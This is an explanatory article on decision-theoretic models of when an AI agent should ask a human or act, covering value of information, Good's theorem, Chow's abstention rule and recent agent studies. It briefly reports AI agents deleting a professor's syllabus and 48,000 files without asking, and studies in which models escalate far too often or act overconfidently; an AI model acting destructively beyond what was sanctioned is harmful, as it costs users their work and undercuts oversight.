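# When an AI agent should ask a human and when it should act: decision-theoretic models

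## What an agent weighs when it chooses between asking and acting

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on a person's behalf. Today it is usually built around a large language model (LLM) and uses tools to edit files, run commands, send email, or buy things. At almost every step, it can act on its own judgment or ask a human first. A query is any request the agent makes to a human before acting, and the ask rate is the share of decisions on which it makes a query.

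Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, treats asking a human as one more action open to the agent, with benefits and drawbacks measured on the same scale as those of any other action. A ten-second answer will sometimes prevent damage the agent would otherwise have done, but asking at every step gives people back the work they hoped to hand over.

### A folder that may still be in use

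Suppose a company tells an agent to free up space in its cloud storage. The agent finds a large folder that nobody has edited for eleven months, but a document from last week links to it. The agent can delete the folder, move it to a cheaper archive from which the owner can recover the files with some trouble, or ask the owner.

The state is whatever matters to the outcome and lies outside the agent's control. Here there are two possible states: the folder is abandoned, or somebody still uses it. The agent cannot see which. What it has is a belief, a probability distribution over the states, and on the evidence of the edit dates and the link it puts the chance that the folder is in use at 10%. Utility is a number for how good each combination of action and state is for the person the agent works for. These are illustrative figures, in dollars:

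| | Folder abandoned | Folder in use |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −100 |
| Archive | +5 | 0 |

Deleting a folder saves 10 dollars in fees if the folder is abandoned, but if it is still in use, somebody has to rebuild the files. Archiving it saves 5 dollars, but if the folder turns out to be in use, the trouble of restoring it cancels the saving.

The expected utility of an action is its average utility over the states, weighted by their probabilities: EU(a) = Σ b(s) · U(s, a), where b(s) is the probability of state s under the agent's belief. Deletion has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, and archiving has 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5. Archiving is therefore the better choice, even though deletion would turn out better nine times in ten.

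Now suppose the agent can ask the owner, who knows the answer, and that asking costs 3 dollars' worth of the owner's time. The agent will delete the folder if it is abandoned and archive it if not. The expected utility of asking is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 3 = 6, which is higher than that of archiving. If the agent had put the chance that the folder was not abandoned at 2% instead of 10%, deleting would have scored 7.8 and asking 6.8, so it should have deleted the folder without asking. Decision theorists call the gain in expected utility from an answer, before subtracting the cost of getting it, the value of information.

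### Four quantities

Most of the models reduce a table like this one to a few symbols. The agent error probability, p, is the chance that the agent's own best choice is wrong in the case at hand. The stakes, L, are the loss if the decision is wrong. The query cost, c, is the total burden of one query, including the interruption, the wait, and the effort of reading the question and writing a reply, measured in the same units as L. The human error probability, q, is the chance that the human's answer or decision is wrong in the case at hand.

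If the agent's best choice has probability p of being wrong, and a wrong choice loses L, then acting alone loses pL on average. Asking a human who is always right costs c, so the agent should ask when pL is larger than c. In the folder example, the agent's best choice is to delete when it believes there is a 2% chance that deleting is a mistake. A mistake would lose 100 dollars, so the average loss is 2 dollars. A question costs 3 dollars, so the agent should delete the folder without asking.

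An action is "wrong" if another would have been better given the facts, even if the result isn't disastrous. When the agent believes there is a 10% chance that someone still needs the folder, its best choice is to archive. That choice is wrong 90% of the time, because deleting an unneeded folder would have saved more. But each such mistake loses only 5 dollars, so pL is 4.5 dollars. Asking is worthwhile there for a modest extra saving, since archiving already removes the risk of disaster. Models with a single L don't capture this difference between mistakes. Where the folder example needs a single L, it is the 100 dollars lost by deleting a folder that someone still needs.

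If the human can err too, handing over the decision costs c + qL. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for a junior LLM agent that can pass a task up to a senior one. On one side stand the price of escalating and the senior agent's chance of error times L. On the other stand the cost of the work the junior agent still has to do and its own chance of error times L. (The letter q in that paper stands for the senior agent's reliability, the reverse of its meaning here.)

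Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, study conversation and name three similar factors in an agent's choice to clarify or commit: the ambiguity of the request, the risk in the task and the cognitive load on the user. These correspond roughly to p, L and c, and nothing on their list corresponds to q. The hidden state in their model is what the user wants, rather than a fact about the world as in the folder example, but the calculation is the same. A request to book a flight to London, for instance, leaves open the budget, the departure time and how many layovers the traveller will accept.

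### Facts, decisions and permission

An agent can ask a human for a fact ("Is anyone still using this folder?"), update its belief based on the answer, and then make the choice itself. It can ask for a decision ("Should this go to the archive or the bin?") and carry out what the human chooses, which is known as deferral. It can also ask for permission, or authorization ("May I delete this?"), which has to come from someone entitled to give it.

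A colleague who remembers the project can supply the fact but may have no authority to approve the deletion. The agent may also be certain that the folder is no longer used, yet have no right to remove it because it belongs to another team. In that case p is close to zero, so pL is too, and comparing pL with c favors deleting the folder. The comparison covers facts and decisions, and it assumes that the agent is permitted to take every action on its list.

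In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a message asks for a fact or for permission. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which studies agents under a limit on interruptions, counts any discretionary request for user input after the first instruction as an interruption, whether it asks for clarification, confirmation or a response to a suggestion. These categories describe the form of the message, so a confirmation may seek either a fact ("this is the 2023 folder, right?") or permission, and the reply may not show which one the human thought they were giving. An owner who answers "yes, go ahead" may be assuming that the agent has already checked whether anyone needs the files. In that case, the reply is much weaker evidence that nobody needs them than the agent may assume.

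### Where the models come from

The oldest source of these models is statistical decision theory. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer set out to apply utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling. A typical problem is how many items in a batch a manufacturer should test before shipping it, when every test costs money and may change the decision to ship. An agent deciding whether to ask a person faces a problem with the same structure, with the person's answer in place of the test result. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces an agent's choice to seek clarification back to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Howard argued that the value of a piece of information can't be calculated from probabilities alone, because it also depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose.

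A second line of research began with machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can label a smudged character or refuse to, and in 1957 C. K. Chow asked when it should refuse. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between a system's rejection and error rates. The model assigns a fixed penalty to declining to decide, which is called abstention, and leaves out what happens to the character afterwards.

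*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It made this estimate with a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

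Horvitz derived the choice from expected utility. The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. Acting is the best option when the user does want it and the worst when the user does not. The line for asking is typically flatter, because an unwanted question annoys less than an unwanted action, and asking before a wanted action is a little worse than simply acting. The lines therefore cross at two points. Inaction is best below the lower point, asking is best between the two, and acting is best above the upper one. These points move with circumstances. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the agent needs a higher probability before it acts. LookOut also had something like the archive option. When it could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the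 calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

### Why language-model agents have revived the question

LookOut offered only one service and faced only one uncertainty, whereas an LLM agent takes requests on almost any subject in ordinary language, which leaves a great deal unsaid. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that simply executes such a request may misread it, with possibly irreversible consequences.

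Recent incidents resemble the folder example. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Anthropic's Claude had deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago, who later recovered them through Dropbox. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At more than 400 files a second, nobody can usefully intervene partway through, so asking helps only if the agent does it before the first deletion.

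Language models have also made the classical calculation practical for open-ended tasks. The calculation needs a list of states, a probability for each and a forecast of how the person would answer, which nobody can write out in advance for every request a user might type. Dong and colleagues prompt the model for a probability distribution over what the user might want and for the likely replies to each candidate question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a model propose possible intentions in plain language and score how well each fits the conversation so far.

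Without guidance, models do not seem to settle on a sensible rate of asking. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) observe that every tool call or committed change contains an implicit decision not to escalate to a human. They gave eight models tasks drawn from records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and comment moderation. Each model saw a case with a note on how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that type, made a prediction, and then chose to implement it or escalate. The paper estimates the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two models the estimate was above 100%, which means the fitted line predicts that they would escalate more than half of even the most certain cases. Neither size nor architecture predicted the estimates. None of the eight is a frontier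 model now, but more reasoning may not solve the problem, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

### The simplest model and its assumptions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also set out one of the simplest models of the choice. The agent makes one yes-or-no prediction and estimates its chance of being right. Escalating takes a fixed amount of human labour. Acting on a wrong prediction causes a loss greater than the value of that labour, and acting on a right one causes no loss.

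It assumes that the agent's probabilities are accurate, so that events the agent gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. But the same study found overconfidence in 66% of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case. In the folder example, if 10% of such folders are in use but the agent believes only 2% are, it deletes the folder, expecting a utility of 7.8. The true expected utility of deleting is −1, while asking would have given 6.

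It also assumes that the human is reliable, so q is zero. This is true by definition in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's set-up, where the right answer is whatever the human prefers. That is reasonable for matters of taste but less safe for facts, since the owner of the folder may have forgotten that the payroll team reads one file in it every quarter.

Dong and colleagues assign every question the same penalty, which they describe as a first approximation because modelling people's cognitive load remains an open problem. *Ask Less, Ask Better* adds extra penalties for questions that demand more of the user or that the agent could have avoided. A question is also more of a burden when the person has already answered many others or is in the middle of a meeting.

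Finally, the story ends after a single decision. A real clean-up involves hundreds of folders, and one answer ("anything from before 2023 can go") may settle many of them. The agent can also put off a question until it knows more, and people can correct mistakes afterwards. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' model, the user can reply to an action with a correction, so acting is also a way to get information, and the agent often concludes that asking first gains nothing. That depends on the correction being easy, as it was for Baude, who had a copy in Dropbox.

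## The value of the information a question brings

An answer is worth something to an agent only if it can lead to a better choice. The value of information (VoI) is the gain in expected utility from deciding after the answer instead of now. The net value of a query is its VoI minus the query cost c, and the agent should ask when this is above zero.

### Perfect and unreliable answers

Suppose the files in the folder would now cost 500 dollars to rebuild, and people can restore files from the archive so easily that archiving saves 6 dollars whether or not anyone needs them. The chance that the folder is in use is still 10%.

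| | Folder unused (0.9) | Folder in use (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −500 |
| Archive | +6 | +6 |

Deletion has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −41, so an agent that must act without asking archives the folder and gets 6. An agent that first learns whether the folder is unused deletes it if so and archives it if not, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The VoI of a perfect answer is therefore 9.6 − 6 = 3.6 dollars. If a query costs 3 dollars of the owner's time, as before, its net value is 0.6 dollars and the agent should ask. Raising the loss above 500 dollars would not change the VoI, because the agent already avoids that loss by archiving.

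A shorter calculation gives the same figure. Archiving is the wrong choice 90% of the time, and the agent forgoes 4 dollars each time, so its average loss is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 dollars. This is the pL of the simplest model, and it equals the VoI of a perfect answer as long as L is the average loss when the agent's best choice is wrong. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses this equality to model when people ask for clarification. The participants in its experiments responded to both their own uncertainty and the costs of the possible actions.

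In symbols, let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action under belief b, so that V(b) = max over a of Σ b(s) · U(s, a). Let P(y) be the probability of answer y, and let b_y be the agent's belief after hearing it. Then:

VoI = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

A perfect answer is the special case in which every answer reveals the state.

The formula also covers an owner who makes mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability q, whether or not the folder is in use. If q is 2%, the VoI drops to about 2.5 dollars, mainly because the owner will occasionally approve the deletion of a folder that somebody needs. In this example the VoI is 3.6 − 54.2q dollars until it falls to zero when q is about 6.6%. Asking an owner who is right nine times in ten therefore has no value. The reply "nobody uses it" would lower the chance that the folder is in use from 10% to 1.2%, but deletion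 beats archiving only when that chance is below about 0.8%, so the agent would archive the folder after either reply.

An imperfect answer is never worth more than a perfect one. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) relies on this when it ranks the uncertain inputs of an engineering model by how much exact knowledge of each would improve a decision. An agent can use the same limit by first checking whether a perfect answer would be worth less than c. If so, it doesn't need to estimate how reliable the human is.

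### Why a free answer cannot lower expected utility

VoI is never negative. The expected utility of any action now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible answer: EU(a) = Σ P(y) · EU(a | y). An agent that decides now must pick a single action without knowing the answer, so it gets max over a of Σ P(y) · EU(a | y). If it waits, it can pick a different action for each answer, so it gets Σ P(y) · max over a of EU(a | y). The best action given an answer is at least as good as the one the agent would have picked without it, so waiting does at least as well on average. It does strictly better unless a single action is best after every possible answer.

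The result is usually named after I. J. Good, who published it in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything they know to one based only on who the jockey is, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that using more evidence leads to better bets on average. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had made a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had proved a similar theorem in a note he never published.

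The proof depends on several conditions, and an agent that asks people questions can break any of them.

**The answer is free.** The proof leaves out c, and c includes any harm done by waiting.

**The condition is that asking changes nothing except the agent's belief.** Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates how it can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who would rather not find out who the villain is first, because that would spoil the novel. In the folder example, the condition fails if the question reminds the owner that the folder exists and the owner starts using it again.

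**The agent's actions don't change how likely the states are.** *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls this act-state independence and points out that extra information can lower expected utility when this condition fails. The paper also lists a technical requirement on the agent's probabilities, which matters when there are infinitely many states.

**The agent will use the answer properly.** It must update its belief by the rules of probability, choose the best action under the new belief, and expect to do both. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst option available, and who therefore has no reason to want information.

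The agent's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. When it asks the owner who is right nine times in ten, the agent has an 82% chance of hearing "nobody uses it", which would lower its probability that the thing is in use to 1.2%. It has an 18% chance of hearing "it's in use", which would raise that probability to 50%. The weighted average of the two is 10%, where the agent started. Skyrms shows that as long as this condition holds, the theorem still holds even when the kind of learning is described very loosely.

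The theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities are exact numbers. Some theories of rationality also allow a belief such as "somewhere between 5% and 20%". Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that, under the plausible existing decision theories, the theorem does not generalise to agents with such beliefs.

Even when all of these hold, the theorem is about what the agent expects. Answers help in practice only if the agent's beliefs are accurate enough. Suppose the agent thinks the owner is wrong 1% of the time, but the owner is actually wrong 10% of the time. The agent expects a free answer to be worth about 3.1 dollars. But it will delete the folder whenever the owner says that nobody uses it, and on average this leaves it 1.8 dollars worse off than archiving the folder without asking.

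### Uncertainty, information gain and value

One possible rule is that an agent should ask when it is very uncertain, and should choose the question that would reduce its uncertainty most. In information theory, the entropy of a belief, −Σ b(s) · log₂ b(s), measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The expected information gain of a question is the average drop in entropy from its answer.

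This table compares the two measures for a perfect answer about the folder:

| Chance that the folder is in use | Information gain (bits) | Best action now | VoI (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02 | Delete | 1.0 |
| 0.8% | 0.07 | Archive | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | Archive | 3.6 |
| 50% | 1.00 | Archive | 2.0 |

The answer is worth most when the agent is almost certain that nobody uses the folder, because deleting and archiving then have nearly equal expected value and the answer can determine which one the agent chooses. At a probability of 50%, the agent is most uncertain, but the answer is worth half as much because half the time it only confirms that archiving was right.

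A question can also bring a lot of information and have no value. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the sales team created the folder and a 50% chance that the marketing team did, the answer would provide one bit of information. But if the folder's origin has no bearing on whether anyone uses it, the agent will archive it either way. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general rule: the net value of a question cannot be positive if the answer changes no belief, no authorization and no value of a later action. The rule includes authorization because a reply can also change what the agent is allowed to do.

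Information gain remains popular because an agent can calculate it without knowing how much any outcome is worth. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, scores a clarifying question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. This is often a fair guide to the question's value, since most of what an assistant does depends on the goal, but it becomes unreliable when some details of the goal matter far more than others.

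In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) tested how useful information gain is in a cooperative version of the game Battleship. A Captain looks for ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a Spotter, who can see the whole board. The Captain has up to 15 questions and 40 shots.

When weaker language models played as Captain, many of their questions had an expected gain of zero (18.5% for Llama-4-Scout and 14.6% for GPT-4o). The researchers then had each model propose several questions, used a program to calculate the expected gain of each over a sample of possible boards, and asked the best one. This nearly eliminated such questions and raised the gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, where the most any question could bring was 0.531 bits. But the two models' F1 scores for targeting,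 which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, rose by only 0.021 to 0.026.

Part of the reason may be that the models could not turn good answers into good shots, as Grand and colleagues suggest, which would violate the theorem's condition that the agent uses the answer properly. When a program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, the score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 for Llama-4-Scout and from 0.450 to 0.782 for GPT-4o. So the experiment shows that information gain is not enough for good decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the models asked about things that didn't matter.

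The program decides when to ask with a simple VoI calculation that uses the chance of a hit as the utility. For each possible answer, it finds the best available shot's chance of a hit, then averages these chances and multiplies the result by 0.95. If this is higher than the chance of a hit now, the Captain asks. With a 40% shot available, a question has to raise the expected chance above 42.1%. Without the discount, the Captain would, by Good's theorem, ask whenever an answer could improve the next shot, so the 0.95 acts as a penalty for asking.

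### An agent that calculates VoI before each question

Dong and colleagues have built a full VoI calculation into a language-model agent. The agent starts with a request, a list of possible actions and a utility for each outcome. It prompts the model for an initial belief, then repeats these steps:

1. It calculates the expected utility of the best action under its current belief.
2. It has the model generate a handful of closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions.
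3. For each question, it has the model predict how the user would reply under each hypothesis, and combines these predictions into a probability for each reply.
4. It adds the question and each imagined reply to the conversation and prompts the model for a new distribution. From this it calculates how good the best action would then be.
5. It averages those figures over the replies, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.
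6. If the best question has a positive net value, it asks that question and updates its belief with the real reply. Otherwise it stops and acts.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task was a game of Twenty Questions. In one version the agent guessed one of 100 animals for 1 point, and in the other it diagnosed one of 15 diseases for 10 points. In another task, the agent predicted which of three flights a traveller would choose, given the traveller's five earlier choices. For the last, an online shopping task, the researchers removed details, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

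The experiments compared the value-of-information (VoI) agent with four other methods: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, instructing the model to ask when needed, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. The VoI agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Two sample games show how the VoI agent differs from one that uses a confidence threshold. Each question deducted 0.05 points. In the animal game, the VoI agent stopped at about 55% confidence, well before a 90% threshold would have allowed, because the one point at stake did not justify many more questions. In the diagnosis game, it kept asking after reaching 90% confidence, and the extra questions corrected a wrong diagnosis that a 90% threshold would have accepted.

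The researchers also varied the penalty for asking a question in Twenty Questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores appear to be totals for ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20 points before penalties.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Its score | VoI agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
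| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Never asking | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changes from row to row, so anyone using an alternative has to retune it whenever the cost changes. The VoI agent only needs to be given the cost. It beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05, but at 0.20 it would have done better by asking no questions.

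The loss at 0.20 must come from bad luck or wrong estimates. The agent asks only when it expects to score higher by asking than by acting at once, even after subtracting the cost of the question. If its estimates are correct, each question therefore raises its expected score, and the whole series of questions must do at least as well on average as never asking. Looking only one question ahead can make the agent stop too soon and miss a gain, but it can't lower the expected score below that of never asking.

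Some of the method's estimates appear to be wrong. If 100 animals are equally likely, the agent's best guess is right 1% of the time. After any yes-or-no question that divides the animals into two groups, it is right 2% of the time on average, so the first question is worth 0.01 points. But in the sample game, the method's estimate for "Is the animal a mammal?" was 0.26.

Step 4 is a likely source of the error. The agent gets its future beliefs by prompting the model again, rather than by applying Bayes' rule to its present belief, so nothing ensures that they average to that present belief. Suppose the model gives a disease a 40% chance now, but 50% whether the patient's imagined answer is yes or no. The question provides no useful information, since the diagnosis would be the same either way. But with 10 points at stake, the calculation values the question at one point, five times the highest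 cost in the table. Dong and colleagues checked calibration and found it reasonable for animals and worse for diseases, but their check compares the model's top guess with the truth, so it would not reveal this inconsistency.

Overestimates could also explain some of the method's success. Seven well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one animal from 100. If each question deducts 0.05 points, the seven deduct 0.35 and bring in almost a whole point, but an agent that valued questions accurately and looked only one step ahead would not ask even the first. If each deducts 0.20, the seven deduct 1.40, which is more than identifying the animal is worth. An agent that overvalues questions would therefore tend to do well when the deduction is small and badly when it is large, which is the pattern in the table.

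The size of the 1.36-point advantage is uncertain too. For the same model and task, the paper's appendix reports an advantage of only 0.26 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question, with the VoI agent scoring 4.05 and a model simply told to ask when necessary scoring 3.79. The appendix also gives never asking a score of 0.70 instead of 0, which would increase the shortfall at a penalty of 0.20 to 1.66.

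### Do agents ask about the facts that matter?

Most agents do no explicit calculation of this kind, and it is hard to judge their questions without knowing what each answer was worth. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes that worth measurable with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and scheduling flights. The agent receives a short request and some incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a program, holds the missing facts but answers only questions about specific objects, not general ones such as "any other constraints?"

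Because each task is a mathematical optimization problem, a solver can work out what every missing fact is worth. It compares two versions of the problem, one in which the fact holds and one in which it doesn't. A plan's loss in either version is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan there, up to a maximum of 1, and a plan that cannot be carried out has a loss of 1. The solver then looks for the safest plan, the one whose worse loss across the two versions is smallest:

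Δ = min over plans of max(loss without the fact, loss with the fact)

This is called minimax regret. Unlike VoI, it uses no probabilities. For the folder, archiving never falls more than 4 dollars short of the best choice and deleting can fall 506 dollars short, so the minimax regret is 4 dollars whether the chance of use is 10% or 50%. It therefore cannot show whether a question is worth asking. But when one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, minimax regret and VoI are both zero.

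In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. An agent that knows only the records could lose 0.353 by not learning this. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 today, which sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same with or without that fact. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin, and 95 of the 235 missing facts are twins.

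The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. The return time of vehicle 1 is worth less once the agent knows everything else about the day's rides, falling to 0.007. A 25-minute limit on rides is worth more, rising from 0 on its own to 0.141 when the agent knows the rest.

Learning bad news is not always useful, because it may not change the best decision. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from 3,250 to 2,800 dollars but leaves the best blend unchanged, so asking about it has no value. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and asking about it has a value of 0.093.

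To find out how real people answer, the researchers had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies when an ordinary language model played the operator. An agent tested only against such a model would therefore get more help than people are likely to give. The researchers used the sessions to build a simulated operator that leaves out facts about as often as people do, and ran their main tests with it.

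They tested four models: GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. When the models had to ask for the missing facts, 58% to 98% of their initial plans could not be carried out, compared with 5% to 28% when they received all the facts at the start. Most of the unworkable plans therefore resulted from facts the models had failed to find out.

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. Before submitting a plan, the other three models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. The gap should have been much wider if they had been choosing questions by their effect on the plan. The gap is also statistically uncertain. Even for GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the widest gap, the 95% intervals overlap (42% to 63% for the facts that mattered and 30% to 53% for the twins).

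The preference disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked more than 11 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. The models had access to a solver throughout, so they could in principle have tested whether a possible fact would change the plan before asking about it. They would still have had to think of the fact, which is harder when it appears nowhere in the records.

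## Abstaining below a confidence threshold: Chow's rule

Chow's rule for character-reading machines uses only the machine's own probabilities, so it doesn't require a forecast of how a person would reply to each question, as a full value-of-information calculation does. For each mark on the page, the machine assigns a probability to every character the mark might be, and it declines to read the mark if the highest probability is below a threshold. Researchers now apply the same test to language-model agents.

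### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a wrong reading has a loss of 1, a correct one has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of c. If the most probable character has probability m, choosing it is wrong with probability 1 − m, so the expected loss is 1 − m. Chow's rule is therefore to reject the mark when 1 − m is greater than c, or equivalently when m < 1 − c.

Suppose an error costs 1, rejection costs 0.2, and a mark has a 70% chance of being a 3, 25% of being an 8 and 5% of being a 5. Reading it as a 3 has an expected cost of 0.3, so the machine should reject it. If the chance of a 3 were 85%, the expected cost would be 0.15, and the machine should read it as a 3. With only two candidates, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so rejection is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error. Combes and Ferrie (2015) point this out in *Cost of postselection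 in decision theory*, which applies Chow's rule to discarded results in quantum physics.

If an error has a loss of L instead of 1, the agent should abstain when pL > c, or equivalently when p > c/L. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) assigns a loss of 5 to misrouting a support ticket and 1 to deferring one. Here c/L is 0.2, so the system should route a ticket itself only if it is at least 80% confident.

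Tests of language models usually score answers in points rather than losses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes test instructions that give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake, where t is the confidence threshold. For t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. Abstaining then scores 1 point less than a correct answer and a mistake scores 10 points less, so c/L is 0.1 and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

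### Why different actions need different cutoffs

The same condition, pL > c, determines when to ask a human who is always right, so Chow's rule is the VoI rule for that special case.

Since c/L depends on how much a mistake would cost, an agent can need very different levels of confidence for two actions. In the first folder example, deleting a folder that somebody uses loses 100 dollars, archiving one that nobody uses forgoes 5 dollars, and asking a question costs 3 dollars. The agent should delete without asking only if it is at least 97% sure that nobody uses the folder. It should archive without asking if it is at least 40% sure that somebody does.

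A single cutoff makes the agent ask either too often or too rarely. With a cutoff of 97%, the agent would ask even when it was 90% sure that somebody used the folder, spending 3 dollars to avoid an average loss of 50 cents. With a cutoff of 40%, an agent that acted on the likelier state would delete a folder with a 45% chance of being in use, for an average loss of 45 dollars, rather than spend 3 dollars on a question.

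The same action can also go wrong in several ways. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, considers robots that receive instructions in ordinary language. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible to carry out or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse. The operator sets a loss for each combination:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
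| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2 because a person who insists may lead the robot to carry it out.

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that an instruction is clear. If the remaining 10% is the chance that the instruction is infeasible, the expected loss is 0.3 for executing and 1.0 for asking, so the robot should execute. If the remaining 10% is the chance that it is unsafe, the expected loss is 2.0 for executing and 1.1 for asking, so the robot should ask, even though its confidence is the same. With these losses, the confidence needed to execute is 67% if the only alternative to a clear instruction is an infeasible one, 83% if it is an ambiguous one, and 95% if it is an unsafe one.

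Derner fitted a system of this kind to household instructions and tested it with three small language models. Its average loss on new household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for alternatives that included stating the losses in the model's prompt. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In settings it was not fitted to, it was significantly better in 19 of 36 comparisons and never significantly worse. It required eleven model outputs per decision instead of one.

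### How many errors an abstention prevents

Let t be the threshold on the agent's error probability, so that the agent abstains when p > t. Let R be the share of all cases on which it abstains, and E the share on which it acts and is wrong. If the designer lowers t slightly, the agent begins to abstain on the cases whose error probability was just below the old threshold. A fraction t of those would have been errors. Each additional abstention therefore prevents t errors on average, and the slope of the error rate against the abstention rate is:

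dE/dR = −t

For illustration, suppose an agent's error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 50%. Then R = 1 − 2t and E = t².

| Threshold t | Abstentions | Errors, as a share of all cases | Errors, as a share of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 9% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1% | 5% |

In 1,000 cases, the first 200 abstentions prevent 90 errors. Raising abstentions from 600 to 800 prevents only 30 more, because the agent was fairly confident about those cases.

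A designer can use the slope to find the costs that a setting implies. A company whose agent abstains on 60% of these cases is treating an error as five times as costly as an abstention. If an error actually costs $50 and an abstention $5, the threshold should be 0.1 and the agent should abstain on 80% of the cases.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, also prove an inequality that amounts to R ≤ E₀/t, where R is the abstention rate, E₀ is the error rate without abstention, and t is the error probability above which the agent abstains. If an agent would be wrong on 1% of cases without abstaining, and its threshold is 3%, it will abstain on at most a third of cases.

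Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rates alone. Integrating the slope from a threshold of zero gives E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s). If the agent's probabilities are correct, a designer can therefore calculate its error rate from how often it would abstain at each threshold, without checking any answers. If a checked sample contains more errors than the formula predicts, the probabilities are incorrect.

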